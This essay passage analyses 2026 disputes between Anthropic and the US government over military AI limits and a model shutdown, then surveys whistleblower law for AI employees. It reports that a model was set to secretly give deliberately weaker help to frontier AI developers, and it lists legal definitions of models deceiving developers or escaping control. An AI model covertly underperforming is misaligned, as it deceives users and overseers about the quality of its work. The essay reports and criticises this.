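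On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear that case. The court had not decided by November 20, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that it would probably rehear the case, because it had reversed three major pro-executive rulings since 2018. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government was expected to appeal Lin's ruling.

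If the September ruling stands, employees who urge their company to refuse a term in a military contract will have to admit that the company could lose much more than the contract.

### Employees who backed a rival

The best-known employee protest came from staff at Anthropic's competitors Google and OpenAI, who began signing an open letter called "We Will Not Be Divided" in late February. They asked their leaders to "stand together" and keep refusing to let the Pentagon use their models for domestic mass surveillance or for killing people without human oversight.

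The number of signatures grew quickly. The Decoder reported an early count of nearly 50 from OpenAI and 175 from Google. Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in 'solidarity' with Anthropic* later reported more than 450, almost 400 of them from Google. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*, published after the designation, reported nearly a thousand.

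The organisers did not work for either company. About half of the first 450 signers did not give their names publicly. Some presumably feared for their careers, and others may have wanted privacy. Engadget reported that all of the signers were verified current employees, which makes the count more trustworthy than that of an ordinary online petition. The count doesn't show what most staff thought, since people who agreed with the Pentagon had nothing to sign.

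These employees were mostly supporting a rival company's management against the government. They were also trying to stop their own managers from accepting terms that Anthropic had rejected. If one supplier refuses and the others agree, the Pentagon loses little, but the supplier that refused loses a customer. The letter's title refers to this problem.

The signers did not necessarily share Amodei's reasons. An engineer who believed machines should never decide to kill, for example, would still have been backing a chief executive who expected that autonomous weapons might become necessary once they were reliable enough.

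Founders and engineers across the technology industry signed a separate letter against the designation, and coalitions of tech workers urged their employers to reject similar demands. At Google, more than 100 AI employees wrote to Jeff Dean, the chief scientist, asking for the same two limits on Gemini, the company's model. Dean had already voiced support for Anthropic's position.

Dean then joined other Google and OpenAI staff in filing an amicus brief in Lin's court. Such briefs let outsiders offer a court information or arguments. The 38 AI employees who filed it warned that the government's actions would "chill open deliberation" among the people best placed to understand how AI could cause a catastrophe.

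To win on free speech, Anthropic had to show that the government's actions would discourage an ordinary person from speaking. The district court cited the employees' brief as support for this point, but the government did not contest it, so Anthropic would probably have won it anyway. OpenAI and Google employees also filed a brief "in their personal capacities" in the Washington case, which the Pentagon won.

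### What OpenAI and Google agreed

OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the Pentagon's break with Anthropic. OpenAI accepted use for all lawful purposes, but said that its contract and technical safeguards still ruled out using its models for mass domestic surveillance or to direct autonomous weapons. If the safeguards work, OpenAI got most of what Anthropic had wanted while giving the Pentagon the clause it had demanded. Otherwise, OpenAI loosened its limits to win a government customer.

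Amodei took the second view. In a memo to Anthropic staff, he called the safeguards "safety theater" and accused OpenAI and the Pentagon of lying about them. The memo leaked to The Information, a technology news site, and the government later cited it in court. Lin noted that the record contained no evidence that officials knew of the memo when they designated the company. Still, executives at other companies may now be more careful about what they tell employees during a dispute with the government.

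Staff and outsiders criticized OpenAI's agreement, and within days the company added more explicit wording against domestic surveillance of Americans. Caitlin Kalinowski, who led its robotics hardware work, resigned in March. She supported a role for AI in national security but thought the company should have deliberated more about surveillance and lethal autonomy before signing.

Google's staff had more warning. On April 27, while Google was still negotiating, Bloomberg's *Google Staff Urge Pichai to Refuse Classified Military AI Work* (2026) reported that hundreds of Google's AI researchers had signed a letter asking the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to refuse all classified defence work. This was much more than Anthropic's two limits, as Anthropic had done classified defence work for years and said it wanted to continue. Google employees had also protested against a military contract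 in 2018, over Project Maven. Soon after the new letter, Google reportedly signed a classified agreement that allowed any lawful government purpose.

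## Who should have the last word: the government, the company or the employee?

Anthropic and the Pentagon disagreed about whether a company that keeps selling to the military can limit how the military uses its product. In his February statement, Amodei agreed with the Pentagon that the military, not private companies, makes military decisions, and that the Pentagon was entitled to choose other contractors.

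People have given four answers to the question of who should decide. Some would leave the decision to elected government. Others defend a company's right to refuse. A third group holds that engineers remain responsible for what they build, whoever gives the order. A fourth wants Congress to set up a process so that no minister, executive or engineer decides alone.

### Elected government decides

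The argument from democratic legitimacy is that war and surveillance affect everyone in a country, so the people who decide about them should answer to everyone. Voters can remove a president but not a chief executive. On this view, when a company and an elected government disagree about a lawful use of AI, the government should win. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's negotiator, called Anthropic's position "undemocratic". He said the Pentagon would not let a company "dictate a new set of policies above and beyond what Congress has passed", according to the national security law site Lawfare.

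Stratechery's *Anthropic and Alignment* quotes Palmer Luckey, who founded the weapons maker Anduril, on a practical problem with letting suppliers set the rules. He argues that even a simple-sounding rule, such as a ban on autonomous weapons except in defence, requires somebody to decide what counts as autonomous and whether protecting a ship that is taking part in an attack is defensive. If the supplier sets the rule, it gets a say in each of those decisions.

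Ben Thompson, who writes Stratechery, agreed with Luckey but based his own argument on power. Amodei had compared selling advanced chips to China to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. If AI is that powerful, Thompson argued, a company that sets its own terms for it is building a rival to the state, and no state will tolerate that. He may well be right about how states will react, which gives an employee reason to expect trouble, but that doesn't make the government right.

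Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, takes a milder version of the democratic view. He said "we have to trust in the democratic process" and called it "bad for society" if companies stop working for the government because they dislike who is in charge (Gizmodo's *Sam Altman Says ‘Government Should Be More Powerful Than Corporations.’ Which Government?*). He disliked surveillance of foreigners but told questioners on X, "I don't think this is up to me to decide" (Fox Business' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman answers questions on new Pentagon deal*). But he also promised that OpenAI would not conduct mass surveillance even if it became legal, because it would violate the Constitution (Semafor's *Sam Altman pledges OpenAI deference to government amid Anthropic rift* (2026)). Altman therefore defers to the government within limits he sets himself, at least until a court rules.

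Deferring to lawful orders is a problem because a lawful order can still be foolish or vindictive. Many lawful actions are also ones that no legislature has considered. Rozenshtein (2026), in *Congress—Not the Pentagon or Anthropic—Should Set Military AI Rules*, noted that Congress had required some reporting on military AI but had set no substantive rules about which applications the military may pursue. When Michael appealed to what Congress had passed, he was mostly relying on the absence of such rules. Gruber (2026), a technology writer who read Thompson's essay as a case against rule by corporations, still observed that Congress was absent from the dispute.

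The June order raised suspicions of revenge. In *The White House vs. Anthropic's New AI Model*, Brown asked why a flaw too dangerous for citizens of allied countries was acceptable for Americans. This was partly because officials had chosen export controls, which apply only to foreigners. That helps explain why the order didn't cover Americans, but it doesn't show that the order was a good idea.

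Defenders of elected government can reply that voters and courts eventually correct bad orders, and that nothing comparable corrects a bad chief executive. Thompson, who was uneasy about AI surveillance, wanted new laws and stronger oversight to deal with it. The defenders' reply is a good answer to anyone who wants companies to overrule governments in general, though it offers less to people the government harms before voters or courts act. A judge suspended one of the two designations against Anthropic within weeks, but the other stayed in force.

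### The company may refuse

Amodei claimed that a seller can decline a buyer's terms, and that Anthropic knew something about its product that the buyer was ignoring. He did not claim that Anthropic should run military policy, and he wrote that the company had never objected to a particular operation.

Rozenshtein accepted that in a system of private property, companies choose whom they deal with and on what terms, so Anthropic could keep its limits and the Pentagon could find another vendor. "Neither side gets to conscript the other," he wrote. But he also thought nobody would want Lockheed Martin to sell the military an F-35 and then tell it which missions the plane could fly.

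In *Where things stand with the Department of War* (2026), Amodei answered that kind of comparison by distinguishing "high-level usage areas" from operational decisions, which he left to the military. The distinction works for clear cases, such as a machine that picks targets with no human involved. Luckey's examples are unclear because an officer has to know whether a planned use falls inside the prohibited area. A company could reduce the problem by writing narrow definitions and letting the military apply them, though it would then have to trust the military's interpretation.

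The appeal to knowledge also supports Anthropic's limit on letting Claude choose targets better than its limit on surveillance. Its staff train and test Claude, so they are well placed to say that it is too unreliable to choose targets. They have no similar expertise in how much privacy Americans should give up for security. Anthropic could explain what a powerful model can do with scattered personal records, but its refusal on surveillance rested on a moral judgement. A seller can make such a judgement without being an expert, but it can't expect anyone to defer to it.

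Critics object that a company profits from its own judgement. In Stratechery's *Anthropic’s Safety Superpower*, written during the June shutdown, Thompson argued that Anthropic's safety decisions keep turning out to be good for business. For Fable, the company began keeping all customer data for 30 days, even though it had promised some businesses that it would keep none. It cited safety and said it would not train on the data, but Thompson expected it to do so eventually.

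Thompson's best example was a restriction on AI research. At launch, Anthropic said Fable would give deliberately weaker help to people developing frontier language models, without telling them. It estimated this would affect about 0.03% of traffic. After an outcry, it switched to openly passing such requests to an older model. Thompson pointed out that a company willing to secretly degrade its product for policy reasons had confirmed some of the Pentagon's worst fears about its suppliers.

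He also thought Anthropic's leaders sincerely believed their safety arguments. In his view, this made the problem worse, because sincere people are harder to talk out of a convenient mistake.

Anthropic can point to decisions that cost it money. Amodei wrote that it gave up several hundred million dollars in revenue by cutting off firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party, and the Pentagon dispute put far more at risk. Critics can call even a costly refusal good marketing, but reading every refusal as marketing and every release as greed doesn't help anyone decide which judgements to distrust. It is more useful to ask whether a particular judgement suits the company's financial interest. In February, Anthropic's judgement went against its immediate interest. In June, when it judged that Fable was safe enough to stay on sale, the two coincided, so outsiders had more reason to want a second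 opinion.

### The engineer stays responsible

The employees who signed "We Will Not Be Divided" asked their leaders to refuse the Pentagon, but they also gave a reason not to leave the decision to them. They wrote that the government was "trying to divide each company with fear that the other will give in" (Engadget). If only executives can refuse on grounds of conscience, competition can eventually pressure all of them to give in, but engineers at several companies can still refuse the same work.

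This rests on an older idea that people remain responsible for what they build even when someone in authority told them to build it. Professional societies have written that idea into their codes. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a society for computer scientists, tells members in its 2018 code that the public good is always the primary consideration. It says they should report signs of risks that might cause harm, and that it may be necessary to "blow the whistle" if their leaders do nothing. The IEEE, which represents electrical engineers and related professions, asks its members to put public safety, health and welfare first and to disclose dangers promptly.

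Neither society gives its members general permission to disobey. ACM warns that misguided reporting can do harm. It expects members to follow laws and workplace rules unless they have a compelling ethical reason not to, and to accept responsibility if they break one. Members must therefore judge for themselves whether their reason is compelling enough. Both codes are also weak. ACM can expel a member, but nobody needs to belong to ACM to train an AI model, whereas doctors need a licence to practise medicine.

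The letter's signers chose themselves and cannot speak for their colleagues. Google's parent company, Alphabet, employed nearly 200,000 people and OpenAI fewer than 10,000, according to Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026). The nearly one thousand signers were only about half a percent of the two workforces. The share was presumably higher among people who work on AI, since most of Alphabet's staff do not.

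Employees also see only part of the evidence. An engineer may know how a model fails but nothing about the threat that made a general want it.

Employees who claim only a right to refuse the work themselves don't need to represent anyone. One engineer can refuse to remove a safeguard, and the company can give the task to somebody else. Employees who want to stop the company altogether are claiming more, so they need better evidence and some reason why their view should outweigh their colleagues'. Caitlin Kalinowski, who left OpenAI because she thought it had deliberated too little, was making the more modest kind of claim, since she asked for a better decision but not for the power to make it.

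### A process set by law

Anthropic obeyed the June order but wanted the government's power to block models to come from a statute. Two days before the order, Amodei had proposed mandatory testing by a qualified third party in four areas of risk, including cybersecurity and biological weapons, according to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook*. Under his proposal, the government could block a model if the assessment showed unacceptable risks.

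In Hyperdimensional's *Leviathan Waking*, former Trump adviser Dean Ball used drug regulation to explain what such a process adds. He wrote that the Food and Drug Administration can reject a drug only for reasons that Congress has listed. It must explain in writing what is wrong, and the company can appeal inside the agency and then in court. Ball wanted an AI law that restrains the government as well as the industry, though he did not want a copy of the FDA.

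The most detailed proposal is in the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets for AI*. Under it, the Commerce Department would publish its criteria for restricting a model, including how severe a flaw must be, along with how much notice a company gets and how it can appeal. Commerce's testing office, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, would assess the model, and the export control bureau could act only on the office's written finding. Congressional committees would receive the finding within 48 hours. An emergency order would lapse after 30 days unless officials renewed it with new evidence.

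The 30-day limit would have made no difference to Fable, which came back after 19 days. The written finding would have mattered more, because Anthropic could have contested it from the start instead of guessing at the evidence.

All of this deals with a government that wants to stop a model. A government that wants to use one more freely needs different rules, which at present it gets mainly by negotiating with suppliers. Another Lawfare article calls this "regulation by contract". Rozenshtein wanted Congress to decide which AI systems the military may buy and what companies must, or must not, build into them. *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* (O'Keefe, 2026) proposed that the executive branch get approval from Congress before it deploys advanced AI in the functions most open to abuse. Rozenshtein also noted that legislation, unlike a company's refusal, still applies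 when the government changes supplier.

Sceptics doubt that any such process would stay impartial. Brown thought it naive to expect Congress to find a neutral way to direct these powers, since whoever can block a model can also favour some companies over others. Others suspect the companies' motives. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted new accusations that Anthropic wanted strict rules to protect its own dominance, and an opinion article, Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon*, made that accusation. A large company can afford months of outside testing more easily than a new rival can.

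The reply is that the alternative is already political. Officials made the June decision in private, using criteria that outsiders could not see, while their colleagues were fighting the same company in court. Published reasons and appeals make favouritism easier to detect and challenge, though they don't remove it.

The objection that a statutory process is slow is harder to answer. Amodei himself opened *Policy on the AI Exponential* by comparing political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a full day to say hello. Emergency powers can speed up a single case once a law exists, but they don't help an employee who has to decide this week about a model that no statute covers. People who favour a statutory process still need to say who decides in the meantime.

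### What happens when the parties change sides

A principle about who decides should hold whether or not one likes the decision. The two disputes of 2026 can be used to test such a principle, because the government was the permissive party in February and the cautious one in June.

| Principle | February: government wants limits removed | June: government wants models withdrawn |
|---|---|---|
| **Elected government decides** | Remove the limits | Withdraw the models |
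| **A company may refuse to supply** | Keep the limits and accept losing the contract | No answer, because the company wants to supply |
| **Engineers answer for their own work** | An engineer may refuse to remove a safeguard | An engineer may refuse to run the models, but not run them against orders |
| **A statutory process decides** | Congress sets the limits on government use | Withdraw the models if a published finding supports it |

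Thompson has been consistent. In February he told Anthropic to accept a subordinate role, and in June he held to that position even though he thought the administration was "very likely wrong about Fable" (Stratechery). The administration also took the government's side both times, but this shows little because it was defending its own authority. A fairer test for its officials is whether they would give their opponents the same powers. Rozenshtein imagined a president in 2029 dealing with xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, after it refused to support asylum processing or civil rights enforcement. He thought that president should be free to drop xAI. Anyone who defends the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk also has to accept that the same president could designate xAI as one, and Anthropic's supporters have to accept xAI's right to refuse.

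In a post that *Export Control for Fable and Mythos* (2026) reproduces, David Sacks accused Anthropic of asking for government regulation of Mythos and then refusing the administration's request to fix or withdraw Fable. This charge of inconsistency is weaker than it looks, because a company can believe both that it may decline to sell something and that the government may stop it from selling something. Anthropic was free to reject the contract term it faced in February, and it obeyed the binding order it received in June.

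The two principles conflict if the government issues a binding order to supply, as Hegseth threatened to do under the Defense Production Act. Anthropic would then have both a right to refuse and a duty to obey, and neither principle determines which should take priority.

The principle of individual responsibility likewise lets people withhold their work but gives them no right to impose it. Suppose an Anthropic engineer was convinced in June that Mythos was helping hospitals fix their software and that the shutdown would get people hurt. Few people would conclude that the engineer had the right to secretly keep it running.

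The hardest case for a statutory process is one in which Congress properly debates mass domestic surveillance and then authorises it. Amodei's complaint that the law had not caught up would no longer apply. But he had also called such surveillance incompatible with democratic values, and a vote in Congress would not obviously change his mind. To be consistent, someone in his position would accept that the government may conduct the surveillance but still decline to help. So even a good process leaves companies and individuals the right to refuse, unless Congress removes it.

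### Is stopping easier to undo than releasing?

Who should have the last word may depend on which decision is easier to reverse. If restarting a model is easier than repairing the damage from a bad release, whoever wants to stop should prevail while the argument continues. This supports the government's position in June and the company's in February. It also explains why it might be right to obey an order to withdraw a model but not an order to remove its safeguards.

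Events in 2026 give this some support. Anthropic restored Fable after 19 days, and the harm to its customers was real but limited. A death caused by a faulty autonomous weapon can't be reversed, and it is hard to be sure that every copy of a surveillance file is gone.

But not every release can be reversed. Anthropic ran Fable on its own servers, so it could withdraw the model from everyone in an evening. Once a company publishes a model's weights, or a thief copies them, nobody can take them back. The argument from reversibility is therefore much stronger against publishing weights than against selling access, where the lasting damage is limited to what users did before the shutdown.

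Withdrawing an AI tool can also do permanent damage. In March, Amodei promised to keep supplying Claude to the military at nominal cost during the changeover, so that soldiers would not lose important tools in the middle of major combat operations. Security teams that lose a tool like Mythos may miss a vulnerability that an attacker then finds.

A rule that always favors stopping is also politically dangerous, because it gives a veto to whoever is most frightened, or to any official who can pretend to be. The rule needs a time limit and a duty to give reasons. With both, it is a sensible default until a court or legislature can decide, particularly where the feared harm is death or the permanent loss of control over a model. It is a poor reason for keeping a product off the market indefinitely.

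### Legitimacy, knowledge and accountability

Much of the remaining disagreement comes from conflating different kinds of question. Ball separated questions of fairness, which politics handles tolerably well, from technical judgements, which it handles badly. People could see without technical expertise that it was unfair of Anthropic to weaken Fable's answers in secret, but they needed expertise to judge how serious the Amazon jailbreak was. Ball thought that officials had tried to make that judgement with little time, little technical background and a grudge against the company.

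He drew on the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield, who would have the public decide how much catastrophic risk to tolerate and have specialised private bodies that compete under public supervision measure that risk. The competition is a weakness because a company that can choose which body assesses it will be tempted to choose a lenient one.

The distinction divides authority in the two disputes in a way that suits neither side. Anthropic had a strong claim to be heard on whether Claude could safely select targets and on what the jailbreak exposed. Its claim to decide was weakest on how much surveillance Americans should live under, which is a political question. But that does not give the decision to the Pentagon, because an official who relies on the absence of a law has no more of a mandate from voters on that question than Amodei does.

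The parties also differ in accountability, which depends on who bears the consequences of a mistake and whether anyone can find out about it. An engineer who refuses a task may lose their job, and a company that refuses a contract may lose a lot of money. Elected officials answer to voters, which is the best reason for giving them authority, but voters can judge them only on what they can see. The government never published its evaluation of Fable, so the public still cannot tell whether the officials who shut it down were careful.

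## What does the law let an employee refuse or disclose?

American law protects AI companies' employees fairly well when they report that their employer is breaking the law, and it protects some of them when they report a grave danger. It gives much less protection to employees who think a lawful decision is wrong, as many dissenters did in the disputes of 2026. Protection also depends heavily on where the employee works, what their job is and whom they tell. This section describes the law in general terms and is not legal advice.

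### Refusing the work

Most American employees work "at will", which means their employer can dismiss them at any time for any reason the law does not forbid, and they can quit at any time. California, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters, makes this the default for any job without a fixed term. A company can therefore usually fire an engineer who refuses to remove a safeguard.

The main exception is for illegal tasks. Section 1102.5(c) of California's Labor Code bars retaliation against an employee who refuses to take part in an activity that would violate a statute or regulation. The state's Supreme Court had recognised a similar right in *Tameny v. Atlantic Richfield* (1980), when it let an oil company employee sue over allegations that he was fired for refusing to help fix fuel prices.

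Refusing is legally riskier than reporting. An employee who reports a suspected violation needs only reasonable cause to believe that it is one, but a California appeals court held in *Nejadian v. County of Los Angeles* (2019) that an employee who refuses to take part in an activity is protected only if the activity would actually have broken a law or regulation.

The Fable order shows how awkward this could be. Suppose that in June a manager had told an Anthropic engineer to leave a French colleague's access to Fable switched on. If the Commerce Department's letter was valid, leaving it on would have been an unlicensed deemed export, and the engineer could have refused. But many lawyers doubted that using a model remotely was an export at all. If a court had later agreed with them, the instruction would have been lawful and section 1102.5(c) would not have protected the engineer, even if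 refusing had seemed sensible at the time.

The section would not have protected an engineer who thought the order was foolish and refused to cut the colleague off. It also would not have protected an engineer who refused in February to loosen Claude's limits for the Pentagon, unless that engineer could name a law that the new uses would break.

Section 740 of New York's Labor Law also protects employees who refuse to take part in something legal if they reasonably believe it poses "a substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety". Under these statutes, an engineer who refused a dangerous but lawful task would have a claim in Manhattan but not in San Francisco.

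None of this allows anyone to defy a binding order. Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, a person who wilfully violates an export control faces up to 20 years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million. "Wilfully" means, roughly, knowing that the conduct is unlawful. An employee who had read Lutnick's letter and then quietly restored a foreign customer's access would find it hard to claim ignorance. The government can also impose civil penalties without proving intent, up to $300,000 (adjusted for inflation) or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater.

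### Acting together

The National Labor Relations Act of 1935 protects employees who act together for "mutual aid or protection", even if they have no union. In *NLRB v. Washington Aluminum* (1962), the Supreme Court sided with seven non-union workers who had walked out of a freezing machine shop.

Those workers were complaining about their own conditions, whereas AI employees who sign a letter against autonomous weapons are mostly complaining about what a customer will do with the product. The Act protects such complaints much less reliably. In *Eastex v. NLRB* (1978), the Supreme Court accepted that employees may campaign on wider political questions that affect them as workers, but added that some causes are too remote from their jobs to be protected. In *Orchard Park Health Care Center* (2004), the National Labor Relations Board, which enforces the Act, found that it did not protect two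 nursing home employees who had phoned a state hotline about excessive heat, because they had called on behalf of the patients.

A letter has a better chance of legal protection if it concerns the signers' own work. For example, staff could ask for a right to refuse military projects without discipline, or protest against a colleague's dismissal. Anthropic employees who complained in June that foreign colleagues had lost access to their work tools would have had a particularly good argument, whatever they thought of the order itself.

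Public criticism of the product carries a further risk. In *Jefferson Standard* (1953), television technicians handed out leaflets attacking the quality of their station's programmes during a dispute over renewing their union contract. The leaflets did not mention the dispute, and the Supreme Court allowed the company to fire the technicians for disloyalty. A public letter that calls a company's new model dangerous without mentioning working conditions seems to carry a similar risk.

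The Act also excludes supervisors, defined as anyone who uses independent judgement to hire, fire, discipline, reward, assign or responsibly direct other employees, or who can effectively recommend such steps. A research lead with three direct reports may count as a supervisor. The Supreme Court has excluded managerial employees as well, meaning those who form and carry out the employer's policies. Jeff Dean, the Google chief scientist who joined the employees' brief in the Pentagon case, almost certainly falls outside the Act. The employees whose objections would matter most to management are therefore the least likely to be protected by it.

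An employee who qualifies has six months to file a charge. The Board can order the company to reinstate them and pay lost wages, but it cannot fine the company.

### Free speech at a private company

The First Amendment restrains only the government, so a private employer does not violate it by firing someone for what they said. Judge Lin could therefore find that the government had unconstitutionally retaliated against Anthropic for its speech, but an employee whom Anthropic fired for criticising Amodei would have no First Amendment claim against the company.

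California fills part of this gap with sections 1101 and 1102 of its Labor Code, which bar employers from controlling employees' political activities or using the threat of dismissal to change them. Signing a petition to Congress about military AI probably counts as political activity, but publicly arguing that a model's release should be delayed by two months is much less clearly political.

The First Amendment matters if a government official caused an employee's dismissal. In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court held that officials may not coerce private parties into punishing speech on the government's behalf. If an official threatened to cancel a company's contracts unless it fired a critic, the critic could sue the official. Proving the threat would be difficult, since officials may lawfully criticise an employee or try to persuade the company.

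### What California's SB 53 covers

Ordinary whistleblower laws protect employees poorly when they report dangers that are not yet illegal. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes a June 2024 open letter in which 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind complained about this gap. LawAI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* identifies the same gap in section 1102.5, which it considers the most important existing protection for staff at frontier AI companies.

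The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, fills part of the gap in legal protection for AI company employees who report dangers. It applies to companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Staff at these companies can also report dangers from the company's smaller models, because the bill's whistleblower chapter refers to foundation models in general.

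Its special protections belong only to a "covered employee", someone responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. There are four kinds of incident:

- tampering with or stealing a model's weights in a way that causes death, injury or damage to property
- harm from a catastrophic risk
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

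A researcher who tests models for hacking ability clearly qualifies for whistleblower protection under California's SB 53. A product engineer who comes across an alarming result probably doesn't, and neither do contractors or the staff of outside testing organisations. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reported that late amendments had narrowed eligibility. According to LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, the law applies only to people whose employment contracts fall under California law.

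The employee must have reasonable cause to believe one of two things. One is that the company's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety as a result of a catastrophic risk. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. A fall in the company's share value does not count as damage. The model must also have done one of three things:

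- given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carried out a cyberattack, or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight
- escaped the control of its developer or user

This definition leaves out many serious harms. For example, a model could persuade vulnerable users to hurt themselves, one at a time, without creating a catastrophic risk in this sense.

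The other ground is that the company has broken SB 53's transparency requirements, which go beyond publishing information. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework and comply with it. They also must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. If such a company promises a test in its framework and then releases a model without doing it, an employee who objects to the release can argue that the company broke the law. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

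In *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, Nolan (2026) reported a watchdog's allegation that OpenAI broke SB 53 by releasing a new model. An OpenAI employee who reached the same conclusion could have reported it even if the model had never hurt anyone.

That employee wouldn't have to be on a safety team, because SB 53 preserves section 1102.5, under which any employee can report a violation of state or federal law, including SB 53. The narrow definition of a covered employee therefore matters most for dangers that don't involve a violation of the law.

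### Who can receive a report, and what happens next

SB 53 protects reports to the attorney general, a federal authority, a person with authority over the employee, or another covered employee who can investigate or correct the problem. The list does not include journalists or outside evaluators of AI models, such as METR, so telling them about a danger is not by itself protected under SB 53. In October, ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reported that OpenAI had dismissed three people for a "breach of trust". One of them, Tomek Korbak, reported being told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR. OpenAI denies that the dismissals were about safety concerns or speaking out.

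Large developers must also run an internal channel through which covered employees can report anonymously. An employee needs only a good-faith belief to use it. The company must update the employee every month on its investigation and any action it has taken in response. At least once a quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, leaving out anyone accused in a given report. The law sets no deadline for finishing an investigation and doesn't require the company to agree with the employee.

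If the company retaliates, the employee can go to court. They must first show that their report was more likely than not a contributing factor in the company's action against them. The company then has to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have taken the same action anyway for legitimate, independent reasons. These burdens of proof matter because the dispute is often entirely about why the employee was dismissed. Sayidali and colleagues describe an OpenAI safety executive who lost her job in January 2026, within weeks of objecting to a product launch. The company said it dismissed her for sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies.

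A judge can order temporary relief if there is reasonable cause to believe that a violation has occurred, and must consider whether the company's conduct would frighten other covered employees into silence. An appeal does not suspend the order. An employee who wins can recover legal fees. Luskin (2025), in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, criticised the law for not providing for damages, although employees can still use remedies under other Californian laws.

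SB 53 has two exceptions for cases involving the federal government. Its definition of catastrophic risk excludes risks from "lawful activity of the federal government". The law also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with the terms of a contract between a federal body and the developer. If a lawful military use of a model endangered thousands of people, a Californian safety researcher might not be able to report that danger under SB 53.

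### New York, Congress and Europe

New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. Like the transparency half of SB 53, it requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. An earlier draft protected whistleblowers, but the version that passed did not. New York employees instead rely on section 740, which covers all employers in the state.

The Whistleblowing International Network's *Whistleblower Protections for AI Employees* contrasts California's emphasis on illegal acts with New York's protection for reports of serious, specific risks to public health or safety. The New York law, Section 740, also covers former employees and some contractors, and does not require anyone to show that 50 people might be hurt. Before going to a public body, the employee must usually make a good-faith effort to tell the employer.

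The federal *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (U.S. Congress, 2025) appears to still be a bill. Senators from both parties introduced it in May 2025 and sent it to committee, and Sayidali and colleagues were urging Congress to strengthen it in August 2026. It will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the current session ends in early January 2027. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reported that Republican senators had blocked attempts to fast-track two other AI safety bills.

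The bill would protect current and former employees and contractors who report violations of federal law or substantial, specific dangers to public safety, public health or national security. According to LawAI, it would also protect those who report security weaknesses that might let a foreign country steal a model's weights. An employee who suffered retaliation could get their job back with double back pay, and the company could not use an arbitration agreement to keep the case out of court.

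The most detailed criticism of the bill comes from people who want it to pass. In *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) object that the bill protects a report of danger only if the company has failed to "appropriately respond". An employee would have to prove both that the danger existed and that the response was inadequate. The company could point to almost anything it had done, such as setting up a working group, and argue that the employee had no protection. The phrase has no settled meaning in federal whistleblower law, so the first people to rely on it would have to test its meaning at their own expense.

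Gitau and colleagues also want the bill to protect people who refuse an order they reasonably believe is illegal. It currently protects disclosures and help with investigations, but not refusal. It also doesn't mention immigration status. A worker on an H-1B visa, which skilled foreign workers commonly hold, generally has up to 60 days after losing a job to find another sponsor, change status or leave the country. Double back pay awarded several years later would do little to help a worker meet that deadline.

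The European Union's Whistleblower Directive has applied to breaches of the AI Act since August 2, 2026. It protects almost anyone who learns of a breach through work, including contractors, job applicants, shareholders and directors. A company with at least 50 workers must acknowledge an internal report within seven days and give feedback within three months after that. Employees can also go straight to a public authority. If the employer then takes action that harms them, it has to prove that it had another reason for doing so.

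The Directive can protect someone who goes to the press, but usually only if they first reported to an authority and saw no appropriate action in time. They can skip that step if they reasonably believe that there is an imminent danger to the public, or that an authority would likely ignore them or expose them to retaliation.

The Directive covers breaches of the law, not danger as such. But the AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, so releasing a model without doing so can be a breach. The Directive also treats conduct that defeats the purpose of a rule as a breach, even if it doesn't technically break the rule. Each member state applies these protections through its own law. An engineer in Dublin can use them, but a colleague dismissed in San Francisco would have great difficulty using them to challenge the dismissal there.

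| | California SB 53 | New York section 740 | Federal bill | EU Directive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Who can report** | Staff who handle the risk of critical safety incidents | Employees, former employees and some contractors | Employees and contractors, past and present | Almost anyone with a work connection |
| **Danger that breaks no law** | Only if catastrophic | Yes, if substantial and specific | Yes, if the company fails to respond appropriately | No, but the AI Act makes some dangers a breach |
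| **Going to the press** | No | No | No | Sometimes |
| **Refusing a task** | No, though section 1102.5 covers illegal tasks | Yes, if illegal or dangerous | No | No |

Britain, where Google DeepMind has its headquarters, has a simpler rule. The Employment Rights Act 1996 protects workers who report information that tends to show a danger to anyone's health or safety, provided they reasonably believe that disclosing it is in the public interest. The danger doesn't have to involve a broken law or a minimum number of victims. The protection does not apply if the disclosure is itself a crime, such as a breach of the Official Secrets Act.

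### When the direction itself is secret

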